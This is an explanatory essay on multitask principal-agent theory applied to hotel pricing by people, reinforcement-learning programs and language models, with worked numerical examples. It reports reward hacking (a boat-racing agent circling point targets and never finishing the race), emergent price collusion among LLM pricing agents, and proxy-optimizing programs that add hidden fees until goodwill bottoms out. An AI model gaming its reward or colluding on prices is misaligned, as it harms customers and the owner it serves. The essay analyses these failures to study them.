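# Rewarding pricing agents on revenue: multitask principal-agent theory and incomplete objectives

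## What an owner delegates when someone else sets the prices

Principal-agent theory is the branch of economics that studies delegation. A principal wants something done and has an agent do it, but cannot fully see how the agent does it. Employers have this relationship with employees, clients with their lawyers, and business owners with whoever sets their prices. The price setter may be an employee, an outside firm or, more recently, a learning algorithm or a language model. Owners commonly reward the price setter on revenue because the booking system or the till already records it.

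Principal-agent theory long dealt with agents who had one job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, extended it to agents with several duties and showed that a strong reward for a duty the principal can measure draws the agent's attention away from duties she cannot measure. To apply that result to pricing, we need to know which duties an owner hands over along with the prices.

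### A hotel and four duties

A hotel owner who lets someone else set her room rates is the principal, and whoever sets them is the agent. She wants prices low enough on a wet Tuesday to fill rooms that would otherwise stand empty, and high enough on the night of a concert that she doesn't sell them for too little.

The owner also delegates the honesty of her fees, whether or not she notices, because the agent decides which charges to include in the room rate and which to add at the last step of the booking. U.S. law requires some of this honesty. The *Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees*, from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, has applied to live-event tickets and short-term lodging since May 12, 2025, and prohibits tactics that obscure or misrepresent the total price. In hotels, this usually concerns resort fees and destination fees, and the trade publication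 Hotel Dive reported on the day the rule took effect that hotels would have to display them up front. An owner may want more honesty than the rule requires, such as truthful names for fees.

Another duty is to keep guests coming back. Software that moves prices with demand can raise revenue now but lose a company money later if customers come to see its prices as unfair. Maestre, Duque and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Fair Dynamic Pricing*, gave this risk as their reason for building fairness into a pricing algorithm. The remaining duty is to price lawfully. This includes following the fee rule and competition law, which forbids the hotel to agree on rates with a competing hotel.

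The month's revenue correctly reflects only one of these four duties, setting room prices. A hidden fee appears in it as extra income, and the loss of a guest who felt cheated and books elsewhere next summer doesn't appear in it. The owner could measure the other duties separately, for example by reading reviews, but Holmström (2016) explains in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, why customer feedback is a weak measure of reputation. People with a bad experience complain more often than people with a good one speak up, some customers have merely had a bad day, and some of the most important ones have no time to comment.

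### Hidden effort and shared risk

In the older theory, the agent has a single duty, which in the hotel would be room pricing. The agent can take more care over it by studying last year's bookings, checking the events calendar and correcting Friday's rate on Wednesday. Economists call this care effort, though Holmström warns against taking the word literally. Effort is a burden to the agent, and the owner cannot observe it. She does observe revenue, but revenue also depends on luck. A full hotel in May may be due to good forecasting or to a trade fair next door. Economists call this problem hidden action, or moral hazard. Since the owner cannot pay for effort, she pays for revenue, which becomes the performance measure.

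In the simplest version, the agent earns a fixed fee plus a share of revenue. This share, α, is the reward strength, or how much the agent's pay rises for each extra dollar of revenue. The agent works harder until the extra pay no longer justifies the extra effort, so a larger α leads to more effort. It also ties the agent's income more closely to luck. If a flood wipes out $200,000 of bookings, a contractor on a 5% share loses $10,000 through no fault of his own. Most people dislike such swings, so a contractor with other offers will accept them only if the owner compensates him with a higher fixed fee.

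The best α balances extra effort against that cost of risk. In the linear model Holmström sets out, it lies between zero and one. It is lower when the agent is more averse to risk or when the measure contains more noise, meaning changes in revenue that the agent didn't cause. It is higher when the agent responds more readily to pay.

The conflict arises only when luck affects revenue and the agent dislikes risk. Without luck, the owner could infer effort exactly from revenue, and could promise the agent a flat fee on condition that revenue reach the right level. If luck mattered but the agent were indifferent to risk, she could lease him the hotel for a fixed rent and let him keep the takings. He would then have every reason to price the rooms well, because he would be the residual claimant, the party that keeps what is left after everyone else is paid.

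A constant share is harder to game than a bonus for reaching a target. Holmström gives the example of a salesperson on a monthly bonus who, if she is hopelessly short of the target in the last week or already past it, does better to push sales into the next month. Under a constant share, she earns the same share of each sale however much she has already sold. Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1987 that, under particular assumptions about the agent's attitude to risk, a straight-line scheme is the best one available when the agent can watch results come in and adjust.

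### The missing incentive pay

In this model some positive share is always worth paying, yet most employees are on fixed pay, as Holmström observes, and firms use pay for performance sparingly. Holmstrom and Milgrom set out to explain this gap. Noise could explain weak incentives, but they wanted to explain why firms pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and the agent would respond strongly to a reward.

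Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a missing clause comes from home remodelling. Delays are frequent and can badly disrupt a household, yet remodelling contracts rarely include a reward for finishing on time. Such a clause can be written, since commercial construction contracts commonly contain one. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to the fact that a commercial buyer can specify and monitor the quality of the work, while a homeowner who pays for speed may get fast but poor work. They also acknowledge a more mundane explanation, which is that homeowners often change the design halfway through, and this would void a deadline.

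The one-duty theory also fits the statistical evidence poorly. If pay trades effort against risk, agents in riskier settings should have weaker incentives. But according to Prendergast, in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, the data suggest a positive relationship between uncertainty and incentives. He attributes this to the way uncertainty affects how much of the decision firms leave to their employees, which in turn affects incentives. This explanation fits pricing rather well, since an owner who knew the right rate for every night would set it rather than delegate the decision.

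An earlier survey, *The Provision of Incentives in Firms* (Prendergast, 1999), nonetheless found considerable evidence that individuals respond to performance pay, but much less evidence that firms design contracts as the theory predicts. The theory must therefore explain why employers so often don't use performance pay even though people respond to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that employers want to protect the unmeasured duties. This is plausible, but the same survey reported little progress in telling the plausible theories apart.

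### What "rewarded on revenue" can mean

All of this theory is about people and firms that earn money. The phrase "rewarded on revenue" now also covers two arrangements in which the price setter earns nothing, and the three are easy to confuse.

A person or firm may earn a share of revenue, as in sales commissions and franchising. In the fast-food chains that Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss, the franchisee pays the parent company a royalty of at most 10% of sales, which amounts to a commission of at least 90%. The hotel might hire an outside revenue manager who takes, say, 5% of room income. In these cases α is a term in a contract, and the agent can spend the money.

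A pricing algorithm can learn from revenue through reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts to collect more of it. *Reinforcement Learning for Revenue Management and Dynamic Pricing*, a student poster by Adams, describes a very simple hotel example. The program tracks how many rooms it has sold and chooses a price, and its reward is the revenue from customers who book. It estimates what each price will bring in at each stage, dividing its attempts between the price that looks best and prices it knows less about. The reward is a number used in the calculation, not a payment from the owner to the program.

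Large online platforms use the same method with real money. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an automated system at Meta that bids in advertising auctions on advertisers' behalf, using their money. Its reward is the total value of the auctions it wins, which leaves out anything else an advertiser may care about.

Finally, an owner may tell a language model, a program that follows written instructions, to raise revenue, and that instruction then serves as the reward. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* prints two such instructions in full. In both, the model receives past prices and profits, along with notes written by an earlier copy of it, and must propose the next price. Its "TOP PRIORITY" is to maximize the user's profit in the long run. One version adds that it should avoid actions that undermine profitability.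 The other encourages it to try "possibly risky or aggressive options for data-gathering purposes" and states that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Neither version mentions fees, fairness or the law.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which competing firms each let a language model set their prices. Two prompts both ask for maximum long-run profit and differ only in their final phrasing. According to the paper, such innocuous-looking differences can substantially alter market outcomes. Researchers still use wording close to that in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025). For example, the prompt in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) also makes "maximizing profit" the primary goal.

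These prompts set profit as the goal, whereas many owners would set revenue. Profit accounts for costs, and "in the long run" lets a model consider whether guests will come back. But whether the model attends to its other duties depends on how it interprets that phrase. The measures used to score such systems are no broader. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) tested eleven frontier models as merchants and reported profit, the share of auctions won and the margin on each win. Profit ranged from $266 to $2,976, a spread wide enough that an owner might well choose a model on that figure alone.

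### Why contracts and objectives leave things out

A complete contract would cover the missing duties by fixing the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, but economists and legal scholars have long regarded such contracts as routinely impossible. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that designers of AI systems face the same problem when they write a reward function. Their example is a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded a learning system with points. The system scored well by circling the targets that gave points, and it never finished the race. An objective is incomplete when it omits part of what the principal cares about, and they consider this kind of misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Several of their reasons apply directly to the hotel.

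One is that nobody thinks of everything. Suppose a wildfire forces the next town to evacuate and three hundred families start looking for rooms. The owner would want to charge them the ordinary rate. But her contract with the revenue manager has no term on evacuations, and the engineer who wrote the algorithm's reward never considered them either. If only revenue counts, the best response to the rush is to multiply the price.

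Even foreseeable cases take effort to write down. The owner knows that fees raise questions, such as how to handle parking for a guest who arrives by train, the cleaning charge after a cancelled night, or the breakfast supplement on a third-party booking site. She could settle each of them in the contract, but that would take weeks of her time and her lawyer's, so she settles the room rate and leaves the rest to good sense. An engineer faces the same choice when each fee needs its own penalty in the reward function, because he has to write and test the code for each one.

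Some contract terms fail however carefully they are drafted, because nobody can establish whether the events they cover happened. The owner might like to pay less whenever a price leaves a guest feeling cheated, but that clause would be worthless because no court could verify the feeling at reasonable cost. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare such terms to rewards that engineers cannot implement with known techniques. The algorithm would need a reliable measure of the guest's resentment, but the hotel knows only that the guest did not book again, perhaps because of the price and perhaps because the guest moved away.

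The argument concerns reward functions. Adding a sentence about honest fees to a prompt takes almost no effort, so the work of drafting is a weaker excuse for leaving it out. But that sentence does little to address an unforeseen event like the wildfire, and it doesn't make resentment easier to observe.

Owners also leave gaps on purpose. Parties to a contract may expect to renegotiate once they know more, or may count on a court to settle a point if it arises. Designers likewise release systems with rewards they plan to revise. For example, a hotel owner might start a pricing program in the low season and plan to add a rule for the summer. This is reasonable as long as the program does no lasting damage before she adds the rule.

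For a human contractor, law and custom fill much of the gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress that they supply implied terms in contracts between people. A revenue manager whose contract never mentions resort fees is still bound by the fee rule, and knows that he can lose the client or his reputation over a charge that guests regard as a trick. A reward function that counts only booking income has no implied terms unless someone builds them in.

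## Predicting which duties a revenue reward will cause to be neglected

An owner who knows that her contract leaves out some duties still has to work out which of them the agent will neglect, and how badly. She can predict this with Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 model and a little calculus. The model's central idea is that paying the agent for one duty changes how hard it is for the agent to attend to another.

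### Attention, cost and a noisy measure

Suppose a human revenue manager has two duties, pricing rooms and looking after guests' goodwill. The second includes checking that fee descriptions are clear and following up complaints about rates. At the start of the period, he chooses how much attention to give each duty, t₁ to pricing and t₂ to goodwill.

This attention has a private cost to him, C(t₁, t₂), expressed in money, and an expected benefit to the owner, B(t₁, t₂). She sees neither t₁ nor t₂, only a performance measure, x = t₁ + ε, where ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Nothing measures t₂, so goodwill work leaves the measure unchanged in this simple version. A hidden fee, which raises revenue while harming the owner, is a case of distortion, a separate problem from neglect.

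The owner pays w = αx + β, a commission plus a fixed fee. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the agent a utility function of the form −e^(−rw), where r measures how much he dislikes risk. If the noise follows a normal distribution, this choice makes it simple to calculate the agent's certainty equivalent, the sure sum he would accept in place of his uncertain pay after allowing for his effort:

αt₁ + β − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ²

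The last term is the risk premium. The variance of his pay is α²σ², so doubling the commission quadruples the premium. The owner is indifferent to risk and expects to keep B(t₁, t₂) − αt₁ − β. When we add the two positions together, the payments between them cancel, and the joint surplus is

B(t₁, t₂) − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ²

The fixed fee β cancels because it only divides the surplus between the two sides. Both can therefore gain from the α that maximizes the surplus, and they can bargain over β separately.

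### The best commission when one duty has no measure

The owner chooses α, and the agent chooses how much attention to give to pricing and to goodwill. Subscripts denote derivatives, so C₁ is the marginal cost of attention to pricing, B₂ is the marginal benefit of attention to goodwill, and C₁₂ is the amount by which attention to pricing raises the marginal cost of attention to goodwill. The agent increases his attention to pricing until its marginal cost equals what it earns him, so C₁ = α. Goodwill earns him nothing, so he attends to it only until further attention would become a burden, which is where C₂ = 0.

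Suppose the owner raises α just enough to get one more unit of attention to pricing. If C₁₂ is positive, this makes goodwill work more burdensome, and the agent cuts it by C₁₂/C₂₂ to bring C₂ back to zero. The owner gains B₁ from better pricing and loses B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂ in goodwill.

On the cost side, the extra unit of pricing attention costs the agent α, since he was already working up to the point where C₁ = α. The small change in goodwill attention costs him nothing, because C₂ is zero. There is also more risk. To get the extra unit, the owner has to raise α by C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂, and each unit of α adds rσ²α to the risk premium. At the best commission, the gain equals the cost:

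B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂ = α + rσ²α·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)

Solving for α gives Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula:

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The numerator is the net value of drawing the agent toward pricing. Duties are substitutes in effort when C₁₂ is positive, and the damage to goodwill is then subtracted. They are complements when C₁₂ is negative, so work on one makes the other easier. Attention to pricing then also increases goodwill, so the goodwill term is added and the owner should pay a higher commission.

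The denominator contains the cost of risk, which depends on noise and the agent's dislike of risk, as it does with a single duty. The new term, C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂, measures how steeply the cost of pricing attention rises once the agent has readjusted his goodwill work. An agent who can drop goodwill work to make room for pricing responds more readily to a commission, so this term is smaller for him. Noise appears only in the denominator, so a less noisy measure of revenue can bring α closer to the numerator, but even a perfect measure doesn't justify a commission if the numerator is zero.

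The commission depends on whether the duties compete for the agent's attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the cross-derivatives of B, which capture whether the owner values good prices more when guests are happy, do not enter the formula. When there are several unmeasured duties that don't affect one another, each duty i subtracts its own term, Bᵢ·C₁ᵢ/Cᵢᵢ, so many small neglected duties can lower the commission as much as one large one.

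Holmström gives an intuitive reason for paying less for the measured duty than it seems to deserve. Suppose the owner can measure one of two duties perfectly and pays the agent the full value of work on it. Cutting that rate slightly loses almost no value, because the last bit of effort was barely worth making. But the cut makes the agent more willing to work on the other duty, which was getting too little effort. Lowering the reward for the measured duty therefore indirectly rewards the other one, and this is the only way to reward it if it can't be measured at all.

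### Teachers and test scores

Holmstrom and Milgrom developed this formula with schools in mind. Supporters of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores expected them to work harder and take more interest in their pupils' success. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers paid by test scores to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, and to drill the basic skills on the test instead.

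The disagreement is largely about C₁₂ in the formula. If teaching a class to read fluently makes it easier to teach them to argue, the duties are complements and the bonus helps with both. If an hour of drill means an hour less of discussion, the duties are substitutes and the bonus for test scores should be smaller. The supporters may be right that teachers respond strongly to pay, but when the duties are substitutes, a stronger response also means that teachers neglect more of what the test leaves out.

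Test-based pay has also led to cheating. Investigators in Atlanta found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 competency test and that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. But Holmström regards the debate over such schemes as less about cheating than about drawbacks such as teaching to the test. A teacher who drops class discussion breaks no rule, so a cheating investigation would not detect the change.

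### A hotel in numbers

The following numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Let the agent's cost be

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 3(t₁ + t₂)

The final term represents work he is glad to do without extra pay. The term ½t₁t₂ makes pricing and goodwill substitutes, with C₁₂ = ½ and C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1. The owner's benefit is B = 2t₁ + p·t₂, where p is the value she places on goodwill attention, and rσ² = 1. A unit of pricing attention is worth 2 to her, so a commission of α = 1 gives the agent half of that value.

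The agent's two conditions are t₁ + ½t₂ − 3 = α and t₂ + ½t₁ − 3 = 0. Solving them gives t₁ = 2 + 4α/3 and t₂ = 2 − 2α/3. With no commission he puts 2 units into each duty. As α rises, he takes one unit away from goodwill for every two he adds to pricing.

Suppose p = 3, so that goodwill is worth 1.5 times as much as pricing. The best commission is then (2 − 1.5)/(1 + 0.75), or about 0.29. An owner who forgot about goodwill and used the one-duty formula, B₁/(1 + rσ²C₁₁), would choose α = 1.

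| Arrangement | α | Pricing, t₁ | Goodwill, t₂ | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 16.00 |
| Best commission | 0.29 | 2.38 | 1.81 | 16.10 |
| One-duty formula | 1 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 15.50 |
| Owner can observe and order both efforts | – | 2.67 | 4.67 | 20.67 |

The one-duty commission leaves the joint surplus 0.5 below what a fixed fee would give, but the owner would have trouble noticing. Her monthly report shows the value of pricing rising from 4 to 6.67, which looks like a great success, but doesn't show the value of goodwill falling from 6 to 4. Her total benefit still rises by 0.67, but she must pay the agent another 0.67 to cover his higher cost, plus a risk premium of 0.5.

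The best commission improves on the fixed fee by only about 0.1, and any commission above 0.57 is worse than none. At these values, an owner who isn't sure how closely the duties compete loses little by paying a fixed fee. The shortfall against the last row is much larger, at more than 4.5, and no commission on revenue can recover it because almost all of it comes from goodwill work that the agent has no reason to do.

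At p = 4, the numerator is zero, so the best commission is zero. At p = 5, the formula gives −0.29, meaning that the owner should charge the agent for bringing in revenue. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that this won't work if the agent can reduce the measure at no cost to himself. A revenue manager can do so by closing rooms to booking, so the commission can't in practice go below zero. The best commission is therefore zero in both cases, however accurately the owner measures revenue.

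### Why the contract is a straight line

The calculation assumes that pay rises linearly with revenue, but no one has shown that linear pay is best in the model as I have set it out.

When the agent makes a single choice at the start, the owner can do better. Holmström recounts an example by the economist James Mirrlees, in which the owner pays a flat wage unless revenue falls disastrously low, in which case she imposes a severe penalty. With normally distributed noise, a disastrous result is overwhelming evidence of slacking, and a diligent agent hardly ever suffers the penalty. By lowering the threshold and raising the penalty, the owner can get as close as she likes to the outcome she would get if she could observe effort directly. Holmström calls the scheme extremely unrealistic.

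Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, justify linear pay by proving that it is best when the agent can adjust his effort as results come in, since he could then game a more complicated contract. If the owner sees only an aggregate such as revenue, pay should be linear in that aggregate. Under this contract the agent keeps his effort constant, so the result is the same as in the 1991 model, which assumes that he chooses his effort once and that pay is linear.

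The 1987 proof requires that the agent's attitude to risk not change with his income, and that he control only the average growth of the results, not how much they vary. Hellwig and Schmidt (2001), in *Discrete-Time Approximations of the Holmström-Milgrom Brownian-Motion Model of Intertemporal Incentive Provision*, replaced the model's continuous time with short periods and found that the best contracts come close to the linear one. If the owner sees only total profit at the end, they must also assume that the agent can destroy profit unnoticed. Edmans and Gabaix obtain similarly simple contracts without assuming a constant attitude to risk, normal noise or continuous time, when the agent sees each period's noise before acting.

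Pricing fits the condition about variation badly, because a revenue manager who holds out for a high rate on a concert night makes revenue more variable as well as higher on average. In *Managerial Incentives*, Diamond (1995) studied managers whose choices matter much more than the cost of their effort, which describes pricing rather well. He found that the best pay then tends toward a proportional share, but only if the agent has a full enough range of choices.

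A different argument for linear contracts assumes that the owner knows the average result of each level of effort but not how likely each possible result is. Expected pay under a linear contract depends only on the average, so she can calculate it without knowing those odds. Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, proved that for an agent with several tasks, some linear contract does at least as well in the worst case as any other contract. But Zuo's agent dislikes all work, so the proof supports using a linear contract but not setting a low or zero commission.

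The shape of the contract matters less for predicting neglect than this literature might suggest. In the hotel example, any contract based on revenue alone leaves goodwill unrewarded, so the agent still sets t₂ = 3 − ½t₁. A better revenue contract could at best remove the risk premium, which would raise the joint surplus from 16.10 to 16.17, still far below 20.67. The time span is a more serious objection. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider the model best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, while a hotel may take several summers to lose its regular guests.

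### When one hour is as good as another

The more closely two duties compete for the agent's attention, the less the owner should pay for the measured one. Suppose p = 2 in the hotel example, so the owner values the duties equally. With no interaction term in the cost, the best commission is 1. With the term ½t₁t₂ it is 0.57, and with 0.9t₁t₂ it is 0.17. As the coefficient on t₁t₂ approaches 1, the best commission approaches zero. When the coefficient is 1, the duties are perfect substitutes, and the agent's cost depends only on his total attention, t₁ + t₂.

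Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1 concerns this case. Their example is a home remodeller whose contract has no bonus for finishing on time. The homeowner can measure lateness but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Suppose a job with none of these is worth nothing to her, however punctual it is, so that in the hotel's notation B(t₁, 0) = 0 for every t₁. Then the best linear contract is a fixed fee with α = 0, even if the remodeller is indifferent to risk.

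The proof compares three kinds of contract. It assumes that the agent is willing to supply some total amount of attention, t̄, without a commission. He would rather work than not up to t̄ and finds more work a burden beyond it, so his cost is lowest at t̄.

Under a fixed fee, the agent supplies t̄ and doesn't care how he divides it, so he follows the division the owner tells him she prefers. Since both duties are valuable, her benefit is a positive amount B*. There is no risk premium, so the joint surplus is B* − C(t̄).

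If α is positive, however small, moving an hour from the unmeasured duty to the measured one raises the agent's pay and leaves his cost unchanged. He therefore moves every hour, and t₂ and the owner's benefit both fall to zero. The agent's cost is still at least C(t̄), and there may also be a risk premium to subtract, so the joint surplus is at most −C(t̄), which is below B* − C(t̄).

If α is negative, the agent abandons the measured duty and gives all of t̄ to the unmeasured one. The owner could ask for the same division under a fixed fee, without exposing the agent to risk. A negative commission therefore cannot do better than a fixed fee, which completes the proof.

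The comparison doesn't depend on risk, but in the one-duty theory an owner could solve the problem by leasing the hotel to an agent who didn't mind risk. Here the commission does harm because it misdirects the agent's attention, so leasing would work only if the agent also took over the value of the goodwill, which is the subject of Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 2.

The sudden collapse at the smallest commission comes from the assumption of perfect substitutes, which few real jobs fit. I expect gradual losses like those in the hotel example to be more common.

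Manufacturing firms show the same concern. According to Holmstrom and Milgrom, they use piece rates relatively rarely, and those that do often monitor quality carefully as well.

### Unpaid work and a willing agent

Proposition 1 depends on the agent doing some work without a commission. Holmstrom and Milgrom suppose that a worker may enjoy working up to some limit and need incentives only beyond it, whereas most earlier theory treated all work as unpleasant. This assumption does not change the best contract in one-duty models, because the owner wants more work than the agent would volunteer anyway. It matters a great deal when there are several duties, because a commission can drive out the volunteered work.

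The proposition also depends on the agent following instructions when he is indifferent. Economists routinely assume this, and Holmstrom's *Lecture Slides* (2016) state it explicitly for the one-duty model, where an agent who is indifferent between two actions picks the one that is better for the principal. In that model, a tiny extra payment could usually make the agent prefer that action. The homeowner cannot use such a payment to secure courtesy, because she cannot measure it.

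A revenue manager on a fixed fee who slightly prefers forecasting to answering complaints will spend all his time on forecasts if the two tasks are perfect substitutes. The fixed fee then protects the guests no better than a commission would. An owner relying on Proposition 1 therefore needs an agent who cares at least a little about doing as she asks. In the hotel example, the agent's own tastes lead him to divide his attention equally under a fixed fee, whatever the owner would prefer.

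### Where a commission does no harm

Complementary duties reverse the advice. If the interaction term in the hotel example were −½t₁t₂, the best commission at p = 3 would be 2, twice what the one-duty formula gives. Duties might be complementary in this way for a revenue manager who reads guest reviews to learn what people will pay and, in doing so, finds out which charges they resent.

A commission is also safe when the neglected duty is worth little. With the original substitutes and p = 0.5, the best commission is 1, the same as in the one-duty formula. If goodwill is worth nothing, as might nearly be the case for a hotel about to close, the best commission rises to 1.14, because it is then worth encouraging the agent to drop goodwill and make room for pricing.

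Finally, the agent may do no unpaid work. Without the term −3(t₁ + t₂) in his cost, he does nothing under a fixed fee and works only on pricing under a commission, with t₁ = α and t₂ = 0. He neglects goodwill either way, so the owner should ignore it when she sets α, and the one-duty answer of 1 is correct. If goodwill is essential, though, no commission on revenue can make such an agent worth hiring. She would have to find a way to measure goodwill or give the duty to someone else.

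### Which of the hotel's duties are at risk

A human revenue manager on commission is most likely to neglect duties that take time from pricing and that he would otherwise do out of pride or habit. One example is checking how a booking site displays the fees, which takes an afternoon, doesn't improve any room rate, and usually turns up no errors. Following up a complaint is similar.

Checks that rarely find anything are especially easy to postpone. Holmström makes this point about BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which he thinks was likely caused in part by pressure for measurable results in exploration. A slight delay in repairing a faulty part, particularly in a backup system, may seem to carry minimal risk, so people under pressure put off the repair. The hotel's equivalent is failing to reread a fee description after the rules change.

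A commission may have mixed effects on the work of getting guests to return. Pricing well requires some knowledge of guests, so the manager may read more reviews, but he may also do less to answer them or fix what guests complain about.

Legal duties differ in how much attention they need. Complying with the fee rule takes regular checking, and a serious breach could cost the owner so much that the duty is close to essential in the sense of Proposition 1. Refusing to fix rates with the hotel across the street takes no time, so it doesn't compete with pricing for the manager's attention, and the effort model gives no reason to expect neglect. He might still agree to fix rates, because doing so would raise revenue and with it his commission.

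## Deciding whether the prediction applies to software

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a revenue manager neglects goodwill because working on pricing makes working on goodwill more burdensome. A pricing program doesn't tire and isn't averse to risk. If private costs were the only source of conflict between duties, an owner could reward the program on revenue as strongly as she liked. She therefore needs to know what takes the place of effort cost, which differs between a vendor that earns a commission, an algorithm that learns from revenue, and a language model that works from instructions.

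### A software vendor on commission

Suppose the owner hires a company whose software sets her rates and which keeps 5% of room income. The agent is the company, and its staff have limited time. An engineer who spends the week on demand forecasts has no time that week to check how the hotel's fees appear on booking sites. The cost function has the same meaning as it did for a human manager, so the 1991 formula applies directly.

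Only the risk term looks doubtful. A flood at one hotel barely affects a vendor with 2,000 of them, so the vendor's dislike of risk, r, is close to zero. But the deduction for goodwill doesn't depend on risk, so the owner should still pay less than pricing alone would justify. Holmstrom and Milgrom call risk aversion "not essential". Leasing the hotel to the vendor doesn't solve the problem when nobody can observe the owner's full return well enough to transfer it.

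In a footnote on sales representatives that are themselves large firms, they add that dislike of work can take the place of dislike of risk. This holds only if the manufacturer also contributes something hard to observe. Otherwise it would do best to give the sales firm the whole return. The hotel meets this condition because the owner provides clean rooms and a polite front desk, and she would have little reason to keep doing so if the vendor took all the earnings.

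Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that manipulation of the measure can lead to exactly the same best commission as noise does. Suppose the vendor can add m to recorded revenue without a real sale, perhaps by taking bookings that it expects guests to cancel, and that this costs it m²/(2k) in staff time. With a commission of α, it inflates revenue until m = kα, and the wasted effort comes to kα²/2. If k equals rσ², the waste equals the risk premium in the earlier model, ½rα²σ². A vendor that is indifferent to risk but can inflate its recorded revenue should therefore get the same commission as the risk-averse vendor in that model.

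### An algorithm that only chooses prices

A single fee can raise this month's revenue and lower the number of guests who return, so a reinforcement-learning program's choices involve a trade-off even though it has no staff and no private costs.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's framework allows for this because t need not stand for hours. It can list what the agent does in each possible state of the world, with each state weighted by its probability. For the hotel, t₁ might be the rate on the night of a concert and t₂ the rate on the night of a wildfire evacuation. An owner who can't tell which state the agent acted in then has the same problem as one who can't tell the agent's duties apart. The month's revenue leaves her with that problem because a $400 room adds the same amount to it whether the guest came for the concert or was fleeing the fire.

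The formula for α is harder to apply to software. A human manager weighs his commission against his private costs, so a smaller commission changes what he does. A program that maximizes revenue alone has no such costs. Halving its reward per dollar halves the score of every price, so it still chooses the same one. This resembles Proposition 1, where even the smallest commission drew all of the remodeller's attention to the measured duty. For such a program, a weak reward has to mean that revenue has little weight relative to something else in the objective.

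### What optimization does to an omitted attribute

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, replace the agent's effort cost with a limit on what the world can supply. They describe the world by L attributes, s₁ to s_L, and the principal's utility, U(s), increases in each of them. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, stops her from having everything at once, because C also increases in every attribute. C was the agent's private cost in the earlier model, but here it describes a shared resource. The agent receives a proxy, an objective that counts only some of the attributes, and changes the world step by step to raise it.

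Their example is a system that ranks content for users. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, all of which compete for users' limited attention. When the proxy includes only the first two, the designers' utility rises, levels off and then falls. Whichever two attributes go into the proxy, utility eventually drops below its starting level.

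By the first theorem, if the optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise a rewarded attribute, and score higher, so the state would not be final. This may not harm the principal much, since the minimum may be quite tolerable.

The second theorem gives the conditions for serious harm. For every utility level u, the set of feasible states that give the principal at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, any large enough change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or unwelcome. Continued optimization of any fixed proxy that omits an attribute and increases in the ones it counts then drives utility down to u or below, however low u is. This also requires that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the set is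 not compact for some u, there is an incomplete proxy that the agent can push to its limit while utility keeps returning to at least u.

The proof of the harmful direction starts with the states worth at least u to the principal. Compactness ensures that one of them scores highest on the proxy. From that state, the agent can lower an omitted attribute and raise a rewarded one. The new state scores higher than every state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. An agent that optimizes the proxy completely will reach a score at least as high, so its final state will also be worth less than u.

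Two attributes are enough to model the hotel. Let R be the extra fee income per booking and G the change in goodwill, both in dollars and relative to charging no extra fees. In this invented example, guests tolerate small fees and resent large ones, so the constraint is G + R²/20 ≤ 0. The owner values R + G, but the program is rewarded only for R.

| Fee income, R | Goodwill, G | Owner's total, R + G |
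|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $5 | −$1.25 | $3.75 |
| $10 | −$5 | $5 |
| $20 | −$20 | $0 |
| $30 | −$45 | −$15 |

The program benefits the owner until fee income reaches $10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain such turning points using each attribute's sensitivity, which is the utility gained by raising the attribute slightly, divided by how much of the constraint the increase uses up. The sensitivity of fee income is 10/R and that of goodwill is 1, so they are equal at R = 10. Past that point, each extra dollar of fees reduces goodwill by more than a dollar, but the program has no incentive to stop.

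The program stops only when goodwill reaches its floor. If goodwill can fall by no more than $5, the program happens to end at the best fee. A floor of −$20 leaves the owner as well off as when she began, and a floor of −$45 leaves her $15 worse off on every booking. The theorem therefore requires that an omitted attribute be able to fall far enough.

### Where a hotel departs from the theorem

Fee income can't keep rising in a real hotel, because guests stop booking. If that happened once fees brought in $12, the program would stop raising fees and the owner's total would be $4.80, only slightly below the best she could get. The owner's losses can grow without limit only if the program can always convert more goodwill into more revenue.

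The loss from damaged goodwill is also limited, though it can exceed the value of one guest. When a guest never returns, the hotel loses only his future bookings. But bad reviews can deter people who have never stayed there, and a penalty for a hidden fee could exceed everything the fee earned.

The theorem also assumes that the agent keeps optimizing and can reach any feasible state. A program that picks from ten room rates and can't change the fees will run out of options early. A hotel with badly set prices still has room to improve. Filling its empty rooms may raise revenue without losing any goodwill, in which case the owner gains.

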